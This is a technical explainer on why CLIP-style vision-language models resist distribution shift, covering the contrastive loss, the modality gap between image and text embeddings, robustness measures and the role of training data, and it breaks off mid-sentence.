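# Robustness of vision-language models to distribution shift and the role of image-text alignment

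## How contrastive models match images with text, and how robustness is measured

A contrastive vision-language model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained together so that a picture and its caption receive similar numerical representations. These models sort photographs into categories, find images that fit a description, and provide the visual input for some chatbots and image generators. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP could then sort photographs into categories without labelled examples of those categories, and it lost much less accuracy than earlier classifiers when the photographs came from an unfamiliar source.

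Researchers disagree about where that robustness comes from. In practice, the models' image and text representations stay well apart, and researchers also disagree about whether bringing them closer together would make the models more robust and less biased. Much of the disagreement depends on what the training objective requires and which kind of robustness an experiment measures.

### Two encoders and one sphere

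Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. CLIP's image encoder is either a ResNet (a convolutional network) or a vision transformer, and its text encoder is a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. A linear projection gives both outputs the same number of dimensions, and the model then divides each vector by its length. Every embedding therefore has length 1, so embeddings differ only in direction.

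Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align in direction. For vectors of length 1, it equals the dot product x·y, which is 1 when the vectors coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It also determines the Euclidean distance between them, because ‖x − y‖² = 2(1 − x·y), so the caption nearest to an image is always the one with the highest cosine similarity.

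Training works through batches of pairs. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each image had one true caption and 32,767 rivals. They had first tried to train a model that predicts the words of each caption, and found that picking out the matching caption was a much more efficient task to learn from. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write the objective as two halves. With xᵢ for the embedding of image i, yᵢ for the embedding of its caption, N for the batch size and τ for a number called the temperature, they are:

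L(image→text) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log ( exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/τ) )

L(text→image) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log ( exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ·yᵢ/τ) )

The fraction in the upper formula is a softmax. It converts the similarities between image i and all the captions into probabilities, and gives the probability of the true caption. The lower formula does the same for caption i across all the images. CLIP's loss is called symmetric because it averages the two.

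The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in cosine similarity affect the probabilities. Radford and colleagues started τ at 0.07 and let training adjust it, capping the multiplier 1/τ at 100. CLIP finished training at that cap, with τ = 0.01.

A batch of three shows the arithmetic. Suppose the cosines between three photographs and their captions are these invented but plausible values:

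| | "dog" caption | "frog" caption | "crane" caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Frog photograph | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Crane photograph | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Dividing by the temperature of 1/100 turns the dog's row into 27, 22 and 20. The true caption leads its rivals by 5 and 7, so its probability is 1/(1 + e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁷) = 0.992, and the loss for that row is −log 0.992, or about 0.008. The other two rows have the same margins and loss. The column losses are 0.003, 0.021 and 0.009. Averaging the row and column losses gives about 0.009 for the whole batch, compared with log 3, or 1.10, for guessing among three options. At a temperature of 1, the same embeddings would have a loss of 1.06, hardly better than guessing.

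### Why a low loss leaves room for a gap

The image and text in each true pair in that batch are about 75 degrees apart, but the loss is still close to zero because it depends only on how much each true pair's cosine exceeds those of the mismatched pairs it is compared with. Adding a constant c to all nine cosines multiplies the numerator and denominator of every fraction by exp(c/τ), which cancels. If every cosine rises by 0.70, the true pairs reach cosines of 0.95 to 0.97 and the loss does not change.

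Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, show the same thing with points in a plane. When each point's true partner is its nearest neighbour in the other set, both the loss and its gradient are close to zero, even if the two sets are clearly separated. The exact minimum places every image at the same point as its caption, but the gradient that moves the embeddings during training nearly vanishes long before they get there.

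Real models stop well short of that minimum. Liang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.82 between the mean of CLIP's image embeddings and the mean of its text embeddings, using 5,000 image-caption pairs from MS COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. In *Mitigate the Gap*, Eslami and de Melo (2024) report an average cosine of about 0.22 for matching pairs in one released CLIP model, an angle of roughly 78 degrees. This separation of images and texts into different regions of the sphere is called the modality gap. Researchers disagree about its origin, and proposed causes include random starting weights, the loss and incomplete captions.

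Liang and colleagues also shifted the two sets of embeddings towards each other, rescaled them to length 1 and recomputed the loss. At CLIP's own temperature, the loss rose. The shift changes the cosines by different amounts because the embeddings differ along its direction, so some true pairs become less similar relative to mismatched pairs. At higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss.

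### Zero-shot classification

A model trained to match images with texts can also classify images. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder embeds each one. The model embeds the image as x and assigns it to the class k with the largest x·tₖ, where tₖ is the embedding of that class's text. This is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder instead of from labelled images, so the method is called zero-shot classification. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs.

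The wording of the class texts affects accuracy. A class name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet contains both construction cranes and the birds called cranes, and "boxer" in a dataset of pets means a breed of dog. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet by using the template "A photo of a {label}." and another 3.5 by averaging over 80 different templates.

The same sensitivity can also reduce accuracy. In an example from Chowers and colleagues, CLIP correctly labels a photograph of a dog when the choices are "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a frog", but labels it a frog when the template becomes "photograph of the". Changing the template can lower a model's accuracy by more than 6%. With margins like those in the table, a rewording that lowers the cosine for "dog" by 0.03 and raises the cosine for "frog" by 0.03 flips the answer.

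### Three meanings of alignment

Researchers in this field use "alignment" for at least three properties, so readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

The simplest is the distance between the means. It is the length of the gap vector Δ, which runs from the mean text embedding to the mean image embedding:

‖Δ‖ = ‖ (1/N) Σᵢ xᵢ − (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ ‖

The distance between the image and text embeddings is zero when they share the same centre. It depends on both the model and the dataset. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports this distance before and after re-aligning CLIP's embeddings. It shrank on three datasets and grew slightly on a fourth, CLEVR, which consists of synthetic scenes.

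The alignment score is the average cosine similarity between matching pairs, and runs from −1 to 1:

A = (1/N) Σᵢ xᵢ·yᵢ

A large gap limits this score. The squared distance between the means, ‖Δ‖², cannot exceed the average squared distance between partners, which is 2(1 − A), so A is at most 1 − ‖Δ‖²/2. A gap of 0.82 therefore limits the score to at most 0.66. When the gap is zero, the score can still be high or low.

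Semantic alignment means that each image lies closer to the text that describes its content than to any other text. Researchers usually measure this ranking by zero-shot accuracy or by retrieval accuracy, meaning how often a search returns the right caption for an image.

Two toy arrangements show how far the geometric measures can diverge from semantic alignment. In the first, two images are on a circle at angles of 10° and −10°, and each image's caption is at the other image's position. In the second, the images are at (0.3, 0.954, 0) and (−0.3, 0.954, 0), and their captions are at (0.3, 0, 0.954) and (−0.3, 0, 0.954), respectively.

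| | Captions swapped on a circle | Images and captions in separate regions |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the means | 0 | 1.35 |
| Alignment score | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Images nearest their own caption | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Contrastive loss at τ = 1/100 | 6.0 | below 0.0000001 |

The swapped arrangement is far better aligned by both geometric measures, but every match is wrong. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to the distance between the mean image and text embeddings, which would stay the same if all the captions in a dataset were shuffled. They also found that a simple shift of the embeddings closes the gap and raises average similarity but does not improve performance.

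In trained models too, a higher alignment score can go with better or worse classification. In the conference version of *Mitigate the Gap*, Eslami and de Melo (2025) compared an ordinary CLIP with SharedCLIP, whose two encoders share most of their weights, after training both on the same 12 million image-text pairs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, SharedCLIP had a higher alignment score (0.54 against 0.40) but lower zero-shot accuracy (56.9% against 61.6%). Presumably the wrong class texts had moved closer to the images along with the right ones. The paper's full method, AlignCLIP, adds a training term that pushes dissimilar images apart. It raised the alignment score to 0.64 and accuracy to 69.4%.

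### Natural shifts and artificial ones

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, divide shifts into natural ones, which consist of unmodified images from a new source, and synthetic ones, which researchers create by altering existing images. Five natural test sets recur in work on CLIP, all built around ImageNet's classes:

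- ImageNetV2 repeats the procedure that produced the original ImageNet test set, with small differences in the crowdsourcing.
- ImageNet-R holds artworks, patterns and other renditions of 200 classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch holds black-and-white sketches.
- ObjectNet shows real objects against random backgrounds, in random rotations and from random viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
- ImageNet-A holds natural photographs of 200 classes, all of which a ResNet-50 misclassified.

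Results on ImageNet-A need careful interpretation because its makers chose images that one particular model, a ResNet-50, misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than that ResNet-50 score near chance on the dataset, while scores rise steeply among stronger models, so a plot of the results bends sharply. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) therefore leave ImageNet-A out of some of their comparisons in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

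Corruptions are synthetic shifts that degrade an image with noise, blur, fog or heavy compression. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) applied 17 alterations to images, each at five strengths, and 16 to text. For example, they added typing errors to the caption "An orange metal bowl strainer filled with apples" in some versions and reworded it in others, such as "Some apples are in an orange metal bowl strainer". They used a separate language model to check that each altered caption kept roughly its original meaning. They measured robustness as the relative drop in performance, (clean score − perturbed score) / clean score. Zoom blur reduced performance more than any other image change, and single-character errors reduced it more than any other text change.

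In zero-shot classification, the equivalent of such text changes is rewording the prompt, as with the dog-and-frog templates above. In an adversarial attack, an algorithm searches for a tiny change to the pixels that makes the model err. Taori and colleagues limited the change in any pixel value to 2/255 in some of their attacks.

Chowers and colleagues mostly work one step further from the camera. They add noise to the embeddings themselves, and define robustness as the probability that the nearest neighbour stays the same:

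Rob = P( NN(y, X) = NN(y, X + ε) )

Here y is, for example, an image embedding, X is the set of text embeddings, NN(y, X) is the member of X nearest to y, and ε is the noise. This measures stability, so a model that gives the same wrong answer before and after the noise is added counts as robust.

Success on one of these tests does not reliably predict success on another. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. A method that protects a model against noisy embeddings or reworded prompts may therefore not improve its performance on ObjectNet.

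### Effective robustness

Accuracy on a shifted test set doesn't by itself show which of two models is more robust. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on both tests, but its accuracy drops 14 points under the shift, while the first model's drops 5. Models that do better on standard data generally do better on shifted data too, so any comparison of robustness has to account for standard accuracy.

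Effective robustness does this by subtracting a baseline:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

In this formula, acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted set, and β gives the expected shifted accuracy of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. To find β, Taori and colleagues applied the logit function, log(p/(1 − p)), to both accuracies of 78 models trained on ImageNet with no special robustness technique, then fitted a straight line. The line fits the ImageNetV2 results almost perfectly.

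In an example using figures from Fang and colleagues, most ImageNet models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, so β(75%) is 63%. A CLIP model with the same ImageNet accuracy loses only 6 points and scores 69%, so its effective robustness is 69 − 63 = 6 points. Effective robustness would be zero for an ordinary model and 12 points for a model that lost no accuracy under the shift.

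Taori and colleagues pair effective robustness with relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention causes, acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), where f′ is the model after the intervention. Both measures are needed because a technique can raise a model's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on both the standard and shifted test sets. On one test set of video frames, models trained to withstand adversarial attacks had 6.7 points of effective robustness on average, but the ResNet-50 models among them had lost 8.5 points of shifted accuracy.

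Effective robustness can also mostly disappear while accuracy under shift barely changes. When Radford and colleagues fitted a new classifier to CLIP's image features using ImageNet's labelled photographs, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy over seven natural shifts fell slightly. A model with higher ImageNet accuracy is expected to be more accurate under shift, so without that improvement CLIP lost most of its advantage over the baseline.

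### Worst-group accuracy

All of these figures are averages over a test set, so they can hide a consistent failure on some of the images. Suppose a test set has 900 photographs of cows on grass and 100 of cows on beaches, and a model recognises 95% of the cows on grass but 40% of those on beaches. Its overall accuracy is 89.5%, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, is 40%. Worst-group accuracy is useful for studying spurious correlations, which are associations in the training data that fail elsewhere, such as the association between an animal and its usual background.

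*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compares 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models on ImageNet-X, a version of ImageNet's validation set with labels for factors such as pose and background. For each factor, the paper tests whether accuracy on the affected images is higher than overall accuracy would predict. The CLIP models did better than the ImageNet models on six of the ten factors, including texture, colour and small objects. They did worse on pose and on partly visible objects, and about the same on background, which is the factor in the cow example.

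### The competing views

Chowers and colleagues argue that the gap between images and texts itself makes models fragile. The further the images lie from the texts, the smaller the disturbance needed to change which text is nearest, so closing the gap should make models more robust. On a broader version of this view, weak alignment also causes biased outputs.

Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to the diversity of its training images, and find that language supervision and the contrastive loss contribute little or nothing. If so, aligning images and text more closely should matter much less than the choice of training data.

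Captions leave out most of what an image contains. Schrodi and colleagues argue that this information imbalance causes both the gap between image and text embeddings and a bias towards objects over their attributes. If so, moving the embeddings after training would not address the cause of the gap.

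## The case that weak alignment makes models fragile

Chowers and colleagues regard the modality gap as a bug and argue that a simple correction to a trained model makes it more robust without reducing its accuracy. They define robustness narrowly, to mean that an image keeps the same nearest text, whether or not that text is correct, when random noise disturbs the text embeddings.

### How distance magnifies noise

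A two-dimensional example shows the mechanism. Two captions lie on a horizontal line, one 0.3 to the left of a midpoint and the other 0.3 to the right. The decision boundary is the vertical line through the midpoint, because every point on it is equally far from both captions. An image 0.1 to the right of the boundary and 0.8 above the captions is closer to the right-hand caption.

Suppose noise lowers the right-hand caption a little and raises the left-hand caption by the same amount. The midpoint between them stays fixed, so the boundary rotates about it and its upper end moves right. The boundary crosses the image after turning arctan(0.1/0.8), or about 7 degrees. An image just as close to the original boundary but only 0.2 above the captions keeps its label until the boundary has turned arctan(0.1/0.2), or about 27 degrees.

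| | Image 0.8 above the captions | Image 0.2 above the captions |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation that flips the label | 7.1° | 26.6° |
| Movement of each caption that causes it | 0.0375 | 0.15 |
| Chance of a flip under random noise | 23% | 0.4% |

The last row comes from a formula in the proof by Chowers and colleagues:

P(label stays) = Φ( w·x / (s‖x‖) )

Here x is the image's position measured from the midpoint, w is the vector from the losing caption to the winning one, s is the standard deviation of the noise in w (0.1 in the table), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For both images, w·x is 0.06. The gap affects the result only through ‖x‖, the image's distance from the midpoint.

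Closing the gap would help real models less than this drawing suggests, because images also differ from texts in directions unrelated to the gap. The average squared distance between an image and its caption is ‖Δ‖² plus a remainder that closing the gap does not change. The CLIP figures in the previous section allow a rough estimate. An average cosine of 0.22 between an image and its caption means a distance of about 1.25, and removing a gap of 0.82 would shorten that to about 0.94. The same noise would then have about three-quarters of its former effect, compared with about a quarter in the drawing.

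### What the theorems guarantee

The proofs assume that the gap vector Δ is orthogonal to every difference between two image embeddings and every difference between two text embeddings. It is as if the texts lay on a floor and the images on a ceiling parallel to it, with content varying horizontally and the gap running vertically. Chowers and colleagues attribute this arrangement to the tight, separate clusters in which the embeddings start training. In trained models, they found that the cosine between the gap vector and the centred embeddings was close to zero for CLIP on MS COCO and for SigLIP, a contrastive model with a different loss function, on ImageNet.

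Under this assumption they prove that moving the texts and images together along the gap makes the nearest text more stable under noise, provided that the noise averages to zero and is equally strong in every direction. They also prove that the move changes no prediction when there is no noise. Both results follow from one line of algebra. Let x be an image embedding, t a text embedding and ε the noise on that text. Let v be a vector at right angles to all differences between texts, so that v·t has the same value c for every text. Adding v to every text gives

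‖x − (t + ε + v)‖² = ‖x − (t + ε)‖² + 2v·ε + (‖v‖² + 2c − 2v·x)

The terms in the final bracket are the same for every text, so they cannot affect which text is nearest. Without noise, only the original distance remains, and the ranking of the texts does not change.

The translation changes the effect of noise only through v·ε, the part of the noise that lies along the gap. If the images are far above the texts, noise that pushes a text upwards brings it closer to every image, whatever the images show. Moving the texts up to the images adds the penalty 2v·ε, which cancels that advantage.

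The gain also depends on how a system compares vectors. If it ranks texts by dot product without first rescaling the disturbed vectors to length 1, the score is x·t + x·ε + x·v. The last term is the same for every text, so the translation doesn't change the clean or the noisy results.

### Closing the gap in a finished model

In real models the gap vector is not exactly at right angles to the texts, so the algorithm first removes the part that is not. It runs principal component analysis on the text embeddings, which yields a matrix V of the directions in which the texts vary, and subtracts the gap vector's components in those directions:

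Δ′ = Δ − VVᵀΔ

The algorithm then adds Δ′ to every text embedding and leaves the encoders unchanged. In text-to-image search, it shifts the image embeddings instead, using their own principal components, because the images are the set being searched. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) reports that shifting the embeddings without the projection shrinks the gap but eventually lowers accuracy.

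The exact projection leaves fewer directions to translate along when the texts vary in more directions. Ten class names vary in at most nine directions, which leaves most of the space free. ImageNet's 1,000 class names outnumber the several hundred dimensions of the embedding, so they can vary in every direction and the projection may leave almost nothing to translate along. Chowers and colleagues therefore offer a variant that protects only the directions in which the texts vary most, which makes the guarantee of unchanged predictions approximate. On ImageNet, with a threshold of 5% of the variance, this variant lowered accuracy by less than 1% and raised robustness by as much as 10%.

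For Gaussian noise, they drew 100 samples per setting and measured stability and accuracy as they moved the text embeddings. Stability rose steadily as the gap closed and fell as they widened it, while clean accuracy stayed level. The pattern held for zero-shot classification and for questions about images. On CIFAR-10 it also held for uniform, Laplacian and Student's t noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 per coordinate. In an embedding of 512 numbers, that gives a noise vector about 0.57 long, more than half the length of the embedding.

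Quantisation is a more practical source of noise. Engineers round the coordinates of embeddings to save memory when storing millions of them, and rounding can change which item is nearest. Chowers and colleagues rounded CLIP's image and text embeddings to equal intervals between −3 and 3, and found that nearest neighbours were much more stable if they closed the gap first. Rounding errors do not always average to zero, so minimising the gap measured after rounding worked best.

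This test is harsher than most uses. A typical coordinate of a 512-dimensional vector of length 1 is about 0.04, and even 256 intervals across the test's range would each be 0.023 wide. A quantiser fitted to the actual spread of the coordinates would introduce much less noise, so the correction would have less damage to prevent.

### Rewording prompts and queries

Users are more likely to change their wording than to add Gaussian noise, but the average effect of wording on classification can be modest. In *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP* (2025), CLIP's mean accuracy over eleven datasets was 62.12% with bare class names and 64.00% with full templates.

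Accuracy on a single class or dataset can vary much more with the template. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports that SigLIP 2 recognised 84% of ImageNet's polecats with the template "a origami {class name}" and at most 52% with any other, although none of the photographs show origami. *Hyper3-CLIP* (2026) describes a model that places its embeddings in hyperbolic space. Its accuracy on one dataset was 3.26% with templates inherited from earlier work and 42.11% with ordinary photo templates.

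In an experiment in *DEFTS* (2026), better templates steadily raised CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. The template made much less difference when images were classified without comparing them directly to the class texts. For this test, the experiment projected the images onto the subspace spanned by the texts, averaged the projected images of each class, and assigned each test image to the nearest average. The subspace separates the classes about equally well under any of the templates, so a template seems mainly to change where each class text sits among the images. This supports the claim that semantic alignment is loose, but it doesn't link the looseness to the width of the gap.

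Search rankings are also sensitive to how a query is worded. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, edited 190 video-search queries and compared how seven models ranked about a million video frames before and after each edit. Their instability score is 0 when two rankings agree completely and 1 when they have no results in common, with extra weight on the top results. The baseline across models was 0.568. Paraphrasing a query or cutting it down to keywords disturbed the rankings most.

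To find overreactions, they related instability to the distance each edit had moved the query:

brittleness = log( instability × D / d )

Here d is the cosine distance between the original and edited queries, and D is the average distance between different queries. Brittleness was highest for trivial edits, such as a change in punctuation or capitalization. Some of this brittleness is expected in any large collection, because many of a million frames will be nearly tied in rank, and a tiny shift in the query can reorder them.

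Tran and Rossetto suggest that the modality gap may add to the sensitivity, but they did not vary the gap. The two most consistently stable models in their comparison differ from the others in their text encoders. One had extra training on text with character-level edits, and the other uses a large language model to encode text. Improving the text encoder is therefore an alternative to narrowing the gap.

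Chowers and colleagues tested rewording on A-OKVQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about photographs. They joined the question to each candidate answer, and the model chose the text whose embedding was nearest to the image's. They replaced the correct answer with other answers the dataset accepts for that question, up to ten in all, and drew three wrong answers at random from the whole answer bank. Across 500 samples per question, accuracy rose considerably as they closed the gap, while accuracy on the original answers did not change.

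Their theorem does not explain this gain. When they embedded ImageNet's class names with more than 400 different templates, each new template moved the class texts in a highly correlated way, and rewording hardly moved them along the gap. By the algebra above, a translation can only counteract movement along its own direction. If a new template moved the texts only within their own subspace, closing the gap would not change any prediction under that template, including the dog that CLIP labels a frog. The improvement on A-OKVQA must come from whatever small differences the reworded answers have along the translation, which a wide gap would magnify. They call their experiments on realistic noise a hint of the method's potential.

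### Relations that captions cannot reach

Alignment can also be weak when an image's embedding contains information that no ordinary caption picks out. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, studied this in ten encoders, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP 2. A search for a dog to the left of a sofa returns images with the dog on either side, and they wanted to know whether the encoders don't record the arrangement or do record it but captions can't retrieve it.

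The test used 103 pairs of photographs. Both photographs in a pair show the same two objects, but one object is to the left of the other in the first photograph and to the right in the second. Given a caption such as "left of", a model should score the matching photograph higher. The ten encoders averaged 50.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

To see whether the embeddings held the answer, they subtracted the embedding of each photograph's mirror image:

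z⁻ = ½( z(I) − z(FI) )

Here z(I) is the embedding of photograph I, and FI is the same photograph flipped horizontally. Whatever the flip leaves unchanged cancels out in z⁻, leaving only what distinguishes left from right. A linear classifier trained on z⁻ identified the arrangement in 77% to 99% of cases, depending on the encoder. Even on the full embedding, accuracy was 65% to 94%.

The captions fail because they differ along the wrong direction in the shared space. The difference between the embeddings of a "left" caption and a "right" caption gives one direction, and the difference between the embeddings of the corresponding photographs gives another. Image-text comparison works only if these directions roughly agree, but in all ten encoders they were nearly perpendicular, with absolute cosines of at most 0.08.

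Mostajabdaveh and Zhou then searched a million captions per encoder for a better pair of wordings. They selected the wordings using half of the object pairs and tested them on the other half. Nine encoders stayed near chance. On the tenth, a convolutional CLIP model, the search reached a median of 67.8% with unnatural wordings such as "somewhat a picture of the the blanket lies on the left-hand side".

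This is strong evidence of poor semantic alignment, and it comes from ordinary photographs with no distribution shift. But it gives little support for closing the gap as a remedy. Adding the same vector to every text embedding doesn't change the difference between the "left" and "right" captions, so the two directions remain perpendicular however close the two sets of embeddings become.

Alignment is not always at fault, either. On cluttered photographs, a linear classifier also failed to distinguish left from right using the full image embedding, scoring 48% to 53%. The same researchers also pasted pairs of cut-out objects onto a plain background and rotated their arrangement. The image embeddings recorded whether the objects lay side by side or one above the other, but in nine of the ten encoders they did not record which object was on which side.

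That information was still available one step earlier, in the grid of features that the encoder computes for patches of the image before condensing them into a single vector. Weighting those patch features by position and storing the result beside the usual embedding raised left-right accuracy from 51–53% to 81–96% in a collection of 118,287 images. Training on more captions about position did not have this effect. The researchers trained 24 small CLIP models on about 370,000 images, in some cases with a spatial relation in every caption, and average left-right accuracy stayed at 50%.

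*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* finds that CLIP also loses information about which words belong together when it compares an image with a text, although its image and text embeddings each retain it.

Xu, Wagner and Boiten (2026), in *From Seen to Unseen*, apply a similar diagnosis to concepts missing from the training data. They argue that images of an unfamiliar concept still form clear clusters, but the text encoder has no useful representation of its name. Their method uses image features to help learn new name embeddings, and it improved precision by 1% to 5%. It also adds a classification loss and several other components, so the gain is weak evidence that poor text representations were the cause.

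### What the theorem implies for shifted images

The translation can change robustness to noisy or reworded texts, but not to photographs from a new source. The algebra above holds for any image embedding x, whether it comes from a clear photograph, a sketch or a blurred video frame. If a sketch lies nearest to the wrong class text before the translation, it lies nearest to the same text afterwards. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch or ObjectNet therefore does not change, just as clean accuracy does not, and effective robustness stays the same. This follows from the theorem, but Chowers and colleagues do not claim it.

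The same reasoning applies to small changes in the image. If a little blur moves an image's embedding across the boundary between two class texts, it does so with or without the translation. Chowers and colleagues write in the abstract of the conference version that models are less likely to change their output after small, meaningless changes "made to the input". For a classifier, the theorem supports this only for changes to the text, and only to the extent that they move the text embeddings along the gap.

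Closing the gap could still affect robustness in two ways under this result. First, in text-to-image search the images are the set being searched, so closing the gap can protect against random disturbances of their embeddings. However, the theorem assumes noise that is independent of direction and averages to zero, while a new camera or heavy fog would probably push many images in a similar direction. Second, the approximate version of the algorithm can change predictions on shifted images because its translation is not quite at right angles to the text embeddings, but the theorem gives no reason to expect those changes to be improvements.

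Measurements under shift also suggest that the width of the gap predicts accuracy poorly. Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami (2025) tested an openly available CLIP model on ImageNet, two natural shifts and 15 kinds of corruption in *Uniformity First*. They measured the gap by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that one set of embeddings must be moved to match the other. Their uniformity loss rises as the image embeddings move closer together on the sphere.

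| Test images | Accuracy | Gap | Uniformity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 67.0% | 1.291 | 0.513 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 74.4% | 1.348 | 0.500 |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 32.9% | 1.333 | 0.538 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 23.1% | 1.311 | 0.715 |
| Gaussian noise in the pixels | 6.0% | 1.299 | 0.855 |

ImageNet-R has the widest gap in the table and the highest accuracy, although it is also easier because it has only 200 classes. Pixel noise cut accuracy by 61 points but widened the gap by less than 1%. Adachi and colleagues count corruption as a cause of the modality gap, but they attribute the loss of accuracy to image embeddings crowding together and retaining less information about what each picture shows. Naming the corruption in the prompt did not help. Accuracy was 22.7%, compared with 23.1% for the plain prompt.

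## The case that training data decides robustness

In 2022, Fang and colleagues gave the best-known explanation of CLIP's robustness. They considered five possible causes: the number of training images, their sources, training on captions, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. They concluded that the sources of the images account for almost all of the robustness. Their explanation does not involve the modality gap.

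Earlier work had already ruled out the number of training images as an explanation for differences in effective robustness. A model trained on a random subset of a dataset is less accurate, but it stays on the same line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift, so its effective robustness does not change.

### Captions against labels on the same images

To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. ImageNet has only labels, but many of its images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and a 2011 release listed every image's web address. They started from those 14.2 million addresses, kept the Flickr images in the benchmark's 1,000 classes, and matched them against its standard training set. Removing offensive text left 463,622 images, each with its original Flickr title, description and tags. In this dataset,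 ImageNet-Captions, the text includes the name of the image's class for 94% of the images.

They trained the same ResNet-50 image encoder in two ways: contrastively, with a text encoder and the captions, and as an ordinary classifier on the labels. With all the images, the classifier reached 48.7% on ImageNet and the contrastive model only 31.5%. A fair comparison needs models of similar accuracy, and classifiers trained on 30% and 40% of the images provide it:

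| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 30% of images | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Contrastive, all images | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Classifier, 40% of images | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |

On three of the shifted sets, the contrastive model scores slightly lower than a classifier of equal accuracy, and on ObjectNet it scores about 2 points higher. Fang and colleagues interpret these results as a single trend shared by both kinds of model. Neither kind is nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

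Using a better text encoder raised ImageNet accuracy to 38.3% but did not increase effective robustness. The encoder came from OpenAI's CLIP, had learned from 400 million image-text pairs, and was kept frozen.

### The same robustness without a text encoder

The second main experiment did the reverse, removing the language model but keeping data that CLIP is robust when trained on. The data came from YFCC-15M, a collection of 14.8 million captioned Flickr images. Fang and colleagues took an image encoder trained on those images with SimCLR, which learns to match two altered copies of the same picture and uses no text. They then kept only the images whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. This left 1.7 million labelled images, 11% of the collection, on which they fine-tuned the encoder as an ordinary classifier.

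The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, and both had more than models trained on ImageNet.

The classifier is about as robust as CLIP, even though it has no text embeddings and therefore no modality gap. This is hard to reconcile with the view that robustness depends on image-text alignment. Captions still helped, because they supplied the labels. Fang and colleagues therefore describe the benefit of language as indirect, because it lets researchers train on varied images that nobody has labelled by hand.

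The remaining two candidates, prompts and contrastive training, explained little. Across more than a hundred combinations of templates and class names, some padded with random words, certain prompts raised CLIP's effective robustness, but only by making it less accurate. Mixing its predictions with random guesses has the same effect, because random guessing loses no accuracy under shift. Image-only contrastive methods, such as SimCLRv2 and SwAV, produced little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet.

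### Mixing data sources

Fang and colleagues' controlled experiments covered only two collections of captioned images, both from Flickr. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (*Quality Not Quantity*, 2022) trained CLIP models on six sources of 5 to 15 million image-text pairs each, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, models from all six sources followed the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy.

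Training on a mix of two sources produced a less robust model than training on the better source alone. A model trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, a dataset collected from web pages, had effective robustness between those of models trained on 15 million pairs from either source. Training on all 30 million pairs gave the same intermediate effective robustness. This suggests that diversity is not simply the number of different sources. If it were, the mixture should have done better than both.

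Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier for two classes. Let θ be the direction that separates the classes in the training data, and θ₁ and θ₂ the directions that separate them in the standard and shifted test sets. In high dimensions, the two accuracies are

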